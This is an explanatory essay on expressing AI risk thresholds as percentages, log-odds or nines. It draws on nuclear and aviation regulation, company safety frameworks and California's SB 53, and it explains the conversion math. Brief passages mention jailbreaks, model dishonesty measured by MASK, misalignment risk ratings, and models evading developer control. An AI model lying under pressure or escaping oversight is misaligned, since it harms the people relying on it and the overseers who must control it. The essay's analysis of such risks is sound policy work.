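# Choosing a Numerical Scale for AI Safety Thresholds: Percentages, Log-Odds and Nines

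## What an AI risk threshold is and why its scale matters

An AI risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or a company will accept from an AI system. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical limits of this kind since the 1980s. The idea is recent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. The commitment did not specify what a threshold should measure or which unit to use, and the unit affects which safety work seems worth funding.

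Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a chatbot, and the share of conversations that end in a specified harm falls from 2% to 1%. On the percentage scale, this is an improvement of one percentage point. The number of nines is how many times 100% must be divided by ten to reach the failure rate, so rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% are one, two and three nines. The safeguard adds about 0.3 of a nine. Log-odds, in base 10, are the logarithm of the ratio of safe conversations to failures, and they also rise by about 0.3.

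Suppose a different safeguard cuts a failure rate from 0.02% to 0.01%. On the nines and log-odds scales, this is the same improvement as the cut from 2% to 1%, about 0.3, but in percentage points it is a hundred times smaller. Both cuts would meet a rule that required an improvement of 0.3 of a nine, but only the cut from 2% would meet a rule that required at least half a percentage point. Neither rule is obviously wrong. Both safeguards halve the failure rate, but over a million conversations the cut from 2% prevents 10,000 failures and the cut from 0.02% prevents 100. A regulator has to decide which harm counts, how often it may happen, over how much use of the system, and which unit to use in the rule.

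### Risk, capability and compute

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whereas everyday speech often uses it to mean probability alone. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance on writing safety standards, uses the engineering definition. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the looser definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard, under which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include opportunities. They prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI because the aim there is to protect people. Under that definition, a failure probability (the chance that a stated harm occurs over a stated exposure) is only one part of risk, so a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack is a far greater risk than a 1% chance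 of a rude reply.

Estimating risk in this full sense is hard, so AI policy mostly limits things that are easier to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations pose systemic risk. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.
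- A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon.
- A **risk threshold** limits the harm itself. For example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it predicts harm poorly, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Capabilities predict harm better, but harm also depends on much else, such as how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with identical test scores can therefore carry different risks. The terms can be confusing because OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits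 that Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds.

### Why a risk threshold should inform a decision and not make it

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds avoid several problems with capability thresholds. A company can set a capability threshold for an ability that does little harm, or overlook an ability that does a lot. It can also set its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons at very different levels of danger without noticing, because test scores in the two fields share no unit. Risk can be measured in the same unit in both fields, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this consistency from risk estimates alone, but a threshold also commits the company in advance to how it will act on an estimate. This prevents it from seeing the estimate first and then concluding that the number was acceptable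 all along. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a regulator need not write today's methods into law.

However, the risk estimates are poor. AI has caused few serious incidents, so assessors rely on modelling and expert judgement, and the outcomes that matter most are rare and sometimes unforeseen. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Some critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with too many uses for its makers to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, as tort and criminal law already do.

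The commitment also has a drawback, because a company that can no longer raise its threshold has an incentive to lower its risk estimate instead. One remedy is to split a scenario into steps and have a different person assess each step, so that nobody controls the total estimate. For example, one person could judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. Regulators may still have to make their own estimates.

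Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Setting a capability threshold this way requires a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm. An analyst starts from the acceptable level of harm and uses the risk model to work back to the capability level at which that limit would be exceeded if nobody added safeguards. A risk threshold can also inform a release decision directly, for instance by requiring a company to notify its board or the regulator when a risk estimate exceeds the limit. In both uses, the risk threshold should be one consideration among several until risk estimates improve.

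AI developers have only partly adopted risk thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) still described the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as built on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability combined with a numerical severity.

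### Numbers, ranges and words

Likelihood and severity can each be quantitative (a probability, a number of deaths), semi-quantitative (a range such as 1–5%, or 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or qualitative ("likely", "severe"). Qualitative limits are easy to agree on but hard to enforce. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' risk thresholds are very rarely qualitative.

A regulator that uses ranges still has to choose a scale, because someone must decide where the ranges begin and end. For example, the draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits how often accidents may expose a person on the site to radiation. The upper limit is 1 in 10 a year for doses of 2 to 20 millisieverts, 1 in 100 for 20 to 200, and 1 in 1,000 for 200 to 2,000. Each band is ten times as severe as the one before and has a limit ten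 times as strict. This is equivalent to adding a nine at each step, though the table is not written in nines.

### An upper line, a lower line and a duty to keep going

Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Below the lower limit, the regulator normally asks for nothing more. For an individual's risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site, ONR sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 and the lower limit at 1 in 1 million per year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the limits are ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

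The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" in Britain comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. No formula defines "grossly". ONR judges each case separately and starts from a factor of 10 for high risks, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). At that factor, an operator who could avert £1 million of expected harm would have to spend up to £10 million to do it.

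In British law, the duty to reduce risk applies at every level, although diagrams of the arrangement suggest that it stops at the lower line. Below that line, the regulator gives the risk less attention. The lines are policy, not law, except for statutory limits on radiation dose. ONR also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing it, whereas they accept a risk as it stands.

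The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that operators and regulators did not always keep to these distinctions and treated the lower lines, then named "basic safety objectives", as targets. The review derives one of these objectives, a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public, from a risk of death of 1 in a million a year. It assumes that radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of death per sievert, however small the dose. The average person in Britain already receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, more than a hundred times as much.

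That calculation does what Koessler and colleagues propose for AI. It uses a model of how harm arises to convert a limit on risk into a limit on something an inspector can measure. Any error in the model carries over to the measurable limit, and critics dispute the 5% figure at low doses. AI developers have no comparable figure, even a disputed one, that connects a test score to expected deaths.

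Britain is now revising the arrangement. In its *Consultation Document* (2026), ONR proposes to rename the lower lines "regulatory focus levels", so that nobody mistakes them for targets, and to raise the 0.02 millisievert figure to 0.1. The review also wanted ministers, not the regulator, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the promised clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026. The United States may go further and abandon its own version of the duty, "as low as reasonably achievable" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). One radiation health physicist there complained of ambiguity about what counts as "reasonable". An AI regulator who copied the two lines would import that ambiguity,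 because the numbers mark only the edges of the zone in which decisions depend on judgement.

### How much, counted over what, and on which scale

Setting a risk threshold means choosing how much risk to accept, what exposure to count it over and what scale to write it in. Arguments about thresholds often confuse these choices. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the United States requires the risk of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France sets the limit at 1 in 100,000. Both limits cover the same harm over the same exposure and are written in the same notation, but France accepts less risk.

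That choice is a value judgement. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies make it in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In AI, companies mostly make it for themselves. Regulators in other industries have set thresholds by looking at the risks people already run, by copying other industries or, more rarely, by comparing costs with benefits. Copying has made 1 in a million a year a common figure for an individual's risk of death. Regulators agree less about large accidents, and their limits for an event that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened an expert meeting and wrote an account of it, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Participants warned that a precise probability can hide how much a threshold depends on judgement.

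The same number can set a different limit depending on the exposure unit, which is whatever the probability is counted over. Britain's upper line is a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a person's death, while the American core-damage limit is the same yearly risk of damage to a reactor. Koessler and colleagues misquote the British lines as risks per plant-year, but ONR states them as a person's yearly risk from a whole site. On a site with two plants, the per-plant reading would allow twice the risk.

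Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each flight-hour. For AI, the unit might be a conversation, a model or a year. A service that handles a billion conversations a year would meet a limit of one failure in a million conversations even with 1,000 failures that year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period could suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then not be counted.

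The scale changes how large differences in risk look, but not the number of people who may be harmed or the exposure. Britain's two nuclear risk thresholds, for example, are 0.01% and 0.0001% a year. An operator who gets from the upper threshold to the lower one cuts the risk a hundredfold. That is a gain of two nines, or two units of base-10 log-odds, but a drop of less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

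Koessler and colleagues' sample wording for a cybercrime threshold is in percentage points, so the scale is fixed before anyone chooses a number. They prefer absolute increases to relative ones because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But everyday phrasing blurs that distinction. Their example of a company's decision refers to a "0.01% increase in the risk" that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk started at 1%, a reader could take this to allow a rise to 1.01% or only to 1.0001%, and these increases differ by a factor of 100.

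## The numbers in current AI safety policies and laws

As of December 2026, the thresholds in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not include a maximum probability of harm, and neither does California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. Companies and lawmakers instead use percentages of test answers, death tolls and dollar sums with no probability attached, one ratio, and words such as "acceptable". None of them writes a risk limit in nines or as a power of ten. The powers of ten in AI law, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations, are amounts of computation.

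### Two percentages that xAI set and later dropped

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closest to a numerical limit. In the framework it published on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) would release a model only if it kept "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The test was an internal set of benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. xAI restricted help with steps such as planning an attack, getting around controls on laboratory supplies, and growing dangerous pathogens.

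The second limit was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The two limits are 5% and 50%, or 1.3 and 0.3 nines.

The exposure unit for the 5% limit is a test question. At exactly 5%, someone who asked 20 different restricted questions would get one answer on average. If each question independently had a 5% chance of being answered, that person would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit also weights all questions equally, so a model could answer every question about one crucial laboratory step and still pass, provided those questions made up less than 5% of the test and it answered none of the others.

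xAI had used the same two limits in an earlier version, and a blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticised them. xAI had not specified whether the 5% applied when users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. According to the same post, xAI also did not report whether it had met the limit. As for MASK, xAI wrote that the results for one coding model raised no serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for coding models.

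The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both numbers. xAI now estimates the probability and severity of each harm, adds a safety margin, and releases the model if it finds the risk "acceptable" (xAI, 2026). The framework does not state how much risk is acceptable or how large the margin is. The 5% limit was crude, but an outsider with access to the test could have checked whether a model met it, whereas no outsider can check whether a risk is "acceptable" without knowing xAI's threshold.

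### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes most of its thresholds in words. One covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for AI that automates AI research is more numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

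The meaning of "double" depends on the scale. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, developers ordinarily triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold increase, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth in one year. This is doubling on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count as equal steps. A reader who doubled the ninefold figure instead would set the threshold at 18-fold and consider it met much sooner.

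Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading. But a regulator who copied the phrase "observe or expect" would have to decide whose forecast counts.

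This threshold also measures research speed. Faster research may lead to harm, but the threshold does not measure how likely that harm is.

### Capability tiers without probabilities

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. The systemic risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures measure severity, but the tiers that OpenAI uses to judge its models describe capabilities. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats.

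OpenAI estimates both the probability and the severity of harm, but it sets no maximum probability. Its caution comes partly from where it places the burden of proof, since it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, gives no probability or death toll. Its main threshold for these weapons applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm usually means probability multiplied by severity, so it could be expressed as a number. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe", and it distinguishes the two levels only in words. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

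Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model's risk as "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that ends in catastrophe. The rating becomes "critical" if continued development could do so, or if release could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The number in one of Meta's cyberattack scenarios is a length of time. In that scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

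Vague words make it hard to compare companies' thresholds. Google's threshold for accelerated AI research requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while Anthropic's requires the rate of progress to double. If progress became 50% faster, it would fall short of Anthropic's threshold, but nobody outside Google could tell whether it had met Google's.

### What "low" leaves undecided

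Anthropic also publishes overall ratings of the risk from its models, including the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In one assessment, Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible". In another, it kept "very low" but said the risk was higher than before. In August 2026, it raised the rating for high-stakes settings to "low", while allowing that the evidence could still support "very low".

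These ratings show that the risk went up, but not by how much. The change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. The ratings also mix the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

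Probabilities stated in words are also hard to combine. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". It adds that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

If safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the chance of catastrophe by this route is at most 0.4% when "very unlikely" means 1%, and at most 2% when it means 5%. Two readers could accept the whole argument and still reach these different answers.

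Two assessors can both rate a model's risk as "low" but disagree about why. One might think its safeguards work well, while the other thinks the model is not yet capable enough to do great harm. The second reason would stop applying as models became more capable, but the shared rating would not show this.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is precise about severity. As xAI quotes it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must also involve one of three things:

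- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives no number for likelihood, so someone has to decide whether a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident is "material", and whether a 1 in 1 million chance is. It also gives no exposure unit.

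A severity cut-off without a probability can also exclude a risk with more expected deaths than one it includes. A 10% chance of an incident that kills 40 people is four expected deaths, but the incident is too small to count if it injures few others and does little damage. A 0.01% chance of an incident that kills 60 is 0.006 expected deaths, and it could count if a court considered the risk material.

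Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 lets AI companies design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise. The law requires the companies to disclose evidence, and government bodies check their claims. One purpose is to gather evidence for later rules. This gives legislators a reason not to set a probability yet. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

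Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more narrowly than California's SB 53 does. It reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but far too small to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic nevertheless used figures close to California's in a draft federal bill that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model could cause about $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people (TechSpot gives both "more than 50" and "50 or more"). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's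 control. An independent evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

On this account, the bill depends on what a model "could" do. Taken literally, "could" covers any harm with a probability above zero. In practice, a judge would have to choose a minimum probability, or at least rule as if there were one.

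The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's main requirement on safeguards, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), is that signatories must ensure that the systemic risks from a model are "acceptable". xAI and OpenAI both use this word in frameworks that refer to the code. Each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and gives a number only if it chooses to.

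| Document | What it specifies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 (replaced) | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test questions; dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | Linear percentage |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Acceptable" risk | Words |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Double the baseline rate of AI progress | Ratio, on a logarithmic scale |
| Anthropic, other thresholds | "Significantly help", "substantially higher odds" | Words |
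| Anthropic, risk ratings | "Low", "very unlikely" | Words |
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage; capability tiers in words | Severity without a probability |
| Google | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Words |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute", "uniquely enable" | Words |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Severity without a probability |
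| Anthropic's draft bill | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion of damage | Severity without a probability |
| EU code of practice | "Acceptable" systemic risk | Words |

### Why developers avoid probabilities

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier AI developers, accepts that risk thresholds are the most direct way to limit harm to society but regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise for now. Like Koessler and colleagues, it finds that AI has too little history for reliable risk estimates, whereas aviation regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. The harm from AI also depends on how people and institutions respond, which is hard to model. The Forum expects difficult arguments over how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

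These objections apply to limits on the probability of a disaster. They are weaker against limits on things that companies can count, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions in a test. That may be why xAI set its percentages for test behaviour. But nobody can convert a 5% answer rate into a probability of attack without estimating who asks the questions and what they do with the answers.

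Outside experts also put other qualities ahead of numerical precision. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts, most of them from an OECD network, to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024. The 166 who took part generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, future-proof, verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments, and that they should account for uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but do not list this among the main points of agreement.

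The participants did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and they warned that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem more desirable.

Few of the current limits meet the experts' criteria. Outsiders could have verified xAI's 5% limit only with access to its internal test. California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to verify after an incident, when someone can count the injured and add up the damage. But a regulator would want to act before a release, when only the likelihood of such harm can be judged, and California's law sets no number for that likelihood.

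### Added risk, compared with what

Several companies try to judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. They do not use the same baseline:

- OpenAI compares the help a model gives to novice weapon-makers with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
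- Meta asks whether someone could already cause the harm with existing tools but without general-purpose AI.
- Google defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other companies' public models can do.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI, 2% with the models already on the market, and 2.2% after a new release. Compared with a world without AI, the risk has risen by 1.2 percentage points and is 2.2 times as high. Compared with today's market, it has risen by 0.2 points and is 1.1 times as high. A limit of 0.5 percentage points on the increase would block the new model under the first baseline and allow it under the second. Companies that adopt the same limit on the same scale could therefore reach opposite decisions about identical models if they use different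 baselines.

There is a good argument for measuring a model's added risk against today's market, because withholding a model prevents little harm if a free one already offers the same dangerous help. Google likewise treats its own added risk as probably low if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

But small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each added 0.2 points, the risk would rise by two points even though no release breached the half-point limit. Each developer could also point to the others' models to justify its own. A fixed baseline such as 2021 shows the total increase, but not how much of it a company could prevent by withholding one model.

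Anthropic faced a similar problem when it revised its policy in 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

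Standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging AI safety practices may undermine such established methods. If the baseline moves whenever a competitor releases a model, the criteria change after planning. Britain's nuclear limits avoid this problem because they apply to the total risk from a site, not to the increase over what other sites already impose.

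## How to convert between percentages, log-odds and nines

Percentages, log-odds and nines are three ways of writing the failure probability, q. Each percentage point represents 10,000 failures per million uses.

The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of q:

nines = −log<sub>10</sub>(q)

The number of nines is −log<sub>10</sub>(q), where q is the failure rate and log<sub>10</sub>(q) is the exponent to which ten is raised to give q. Ten to the power of −3 is 0.001, so a failure rate of 0.001, or 0.1%, is three nines. The scale starts at zero, where failure is certain, and has no upper limit. The formula for converting nines back to a failure rate is q = 10<sup>−nines</sup>.

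Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of safety, the ratio of safe outcomes to failures (9 to 1 at a failure rate of 10%):

log-odds = log<sub>10</sub>((1 − q)/q)

The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit. It is zero when safety and failure are equally likely, positive when safety is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The formula q = 1/(1 + 10<sup>log-odds</sup>) converts log-odds back to the probability of failure, q.

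| Failure probability | Odds of safety | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 to 99 | −1.996 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 1 to 9 | −0.954 | 0.046 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.301 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.954 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 1.996 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 3.000 | 3 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 999,999 to 1 | 6.000 | 6 |

The last two columns are almost the same at the bottom of the table and very different at the top. The reason is that the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms:

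log-odds = log<sub>10</sub>(1 − q) − log<sub>10</sub>(q) = nines + log<sub>10</sub>(1 − q)

Log-odds therefore equal nines plus log<sub>10</sub>(1 − q), which is never positive. This difference is −0.004 at a failure rate of 1%, −0.05 at 10%, −0.3 at 50% and −1 at 90%, and it approaches zero as failures become rarer. A regulator can treat log-odds and nines as the same number below 1%, but the choice between them starts to matter above 10%. For example, xAI's retired limit of 50% on dishonest answers was 0.3 nines but zero log-odds.

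Gains in nines and log-odds differ at ordinary medical risks. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a drug trial in which 858 of 3,424 men on a placebo developed prostate cancer over four years, compared with 659 of 3,305 men who took dutasteride. The risk fell from 25% to 20%, a gain of 0.10 nines. The log-odds of avoiding prostate cancer rose by 0.13, almost a third more. The gain in nines depends only on the relative risk, which is one failure probability divided by the other (here 0.80). The gain in log-odds depends on the ratio of the odds (0.74).

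Log-odds also need a stated base. Statisticians usually use natural logarithms, which make every figure 2.3 times as large as in base 10. A gain of 1 in natural log-odds is therefore less than half as large as a gain of 1 in the table above, which uses base 10.

### Where the scales come from

Engineers already used nines to describe service availability and material purity. In October 2021, the mathematician Terence Tao proposed using them for the chance of avoiding death, illness or accident, and called the unit "nines of safety". He objected that the same percentage can be good or bad depending on the context. *Nines of safety*, a forum post about the proposal, restates his point by contrasting 60% of the vote, which is a landslide, with a 60% chance of surviving an operation, which is alarming. Tao rounds to the nearest tenth of a nine because risk estimates are rarely more precise than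 that. A tenth of a nine changes the failure rate by a factor of about 1.26.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) brought the same formula into AI safety as "nines of reliability". The paper deals with catastrophes that humanity could not recover from, so the useful quantity is how long humanity can expect to last. If each year carries the same independent probability q of catastrophe, the average wait is 1/q years. That is 1,000 years at three nines a year and 10,000 at four, so each extra nine multiplies the expected lifetime by ten. The paper calls the assumption of constant risk simplistic, and it is hard to defend for a technology that changes every few months. *Nines of Reliability*, in Hendrycks's later textbook *AI Safety Book*, repeats the result and includes exercises that convert reliabilities of 98% and 99% into 1.699 and 2 nines.

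*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) makes the case for log-odds. It collects safety limits from fields including construction, aviation and nuclear power and converts them to base-10 log-odds, to show that most of these fields demand far more safety than people seem to expect of AI, although much less is at stake. The fuller tables in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* give log-odds of failure rather than safety, so the signs are the reverse of those used here and a more negative number is safer. The Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper that turned out to have a 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse, appears as −1.18. This is equivalent to +1.18 in log-odds of safety, or 1.20 nines.

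Zamalloa-Chion suggests dropping the decimals of a log-odds figure to get the rough number of nines. This fails for the round numbers people are likely to use. For example, 99.99% has four nines, but its log-odds are 3.99996, so dropping the decimals gives three. Rounding to the nearest tenth first avoids the problem.

Logarithmic safety scales are older than any of these proposals. *Risk watch* (Urquhart and Heilmann, 1984) proposed one, and the mathematician John Allen Paulos included another in *Innumeracy* (1988). *Numbers* (Hartston, 1994) explains Paulos's index as the logarithm of the number of people who take part in an activity for each one who dies from it in a year. The index therefore equals the number of nines of yearly safety from death. Driving scored 3.7, lightning 6.7 and one game of Russian roulette a year 0.8.

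On other scales, a bigger number means more danger. *Risk language and dialects* (Calman and Royston, 1997) subtracts the number of nines from 10, so certain harm scores 10 and a risk of 1 in 10 billion, which would probably affect nobody on Earth, scores 0. It compares a 1 in 100 risk to about one person per street, and a 1 in 10,000 risk to one per small town. Calman and Royston thought whole numbers would usually be enough, since many risks are known only to within a factor of ten. But whole numbers would hide the effect of the safeguard that cut failures from 2% to 1%, because both rates round to 8. The statistician Frank Duckworth's "riskometer" ran from 0 for safety to 8 for certain death, and World Wide Words noted that people struggled with its logarithms.

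A rule that required "a score of at least 6" would be ambiguous because so many scales are in use. A score of 6 means a 1 in a million chance of death in a year on Paulos's index, but a 1 in 10,000 chance on Calman and Royston's scale.

The main alternative to these scales is a linear unit, the micromort, which is a one in a million chance of death. Ronald Howard coined the term in 1980, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. Howard (2009), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, also defined the microprobability, a one in a million chance of any outcome. These units keep small risks readable without a logarithm. *Micromorts* (2012) points out that "0.000008" is awkward to talk about, but a hang-gliding flight at 8 micromorts is easy to compare with the same risk from driving about 3,000 kilometres. Britain's lower and upper thresholds for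 an individual's risk of death from a nuclear site become 1 and 100 micromorts a year. To convert, nines = 6 − log<sub>10</sub>(micromorts), so 8 micromorts is 5.1 nines.

### What adds on each scale

Each scale turns a different calculation into plain addition, and using the wrong one gives wrong answers.

Nines add when a harm has to get past several barriers. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks 95% of the dangerous answers the chatbot produces. A dangerous answer reaches the user only if both fail, which happens for 2% × 5% = 0.1% of dangerous requests. In nines, this is 1.7 + 1.3 = 3. Tao similarly says that a precaution with a given number of nines adds that number to the existing level of safety.

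Adding the log-odds of independent barriers gives the wrong total, and the error is large when the barriers are weak. Two independent barriers that each fail half the time let through 25% of dangerous requests. Each barrier has 0.3 nines, and adding these gives the correct total of 0.6. Each barrier's log-odds are zero, so their sum is also zero, which would mean that 50% of dangerous requests still get through and the second barrier does nothing.

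The second barrier's failure rate has to be measured on the cases that get past the first, unless the two barriers fail independently. A developer who tested the filter on a general sample of dangerous answers might find that it blocks 95% of them. But requests worded cleverly enough to get past the chatbot may also produce answers that get past the filter. If the filter blocks only 60% of those answers, the overall failure rate is 2% × 40% = 0.8%, or 2.1 nines instead of three.

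Aircraft designers have made this mistake. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, with separate pumps, fluid reservoirs and power sources. Aviation experts considered the loss of all three impossible, so pilots did not train for it. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and the debris disabled all three at once.

Log-odds add when someone combines evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a claim after a new observation:

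new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

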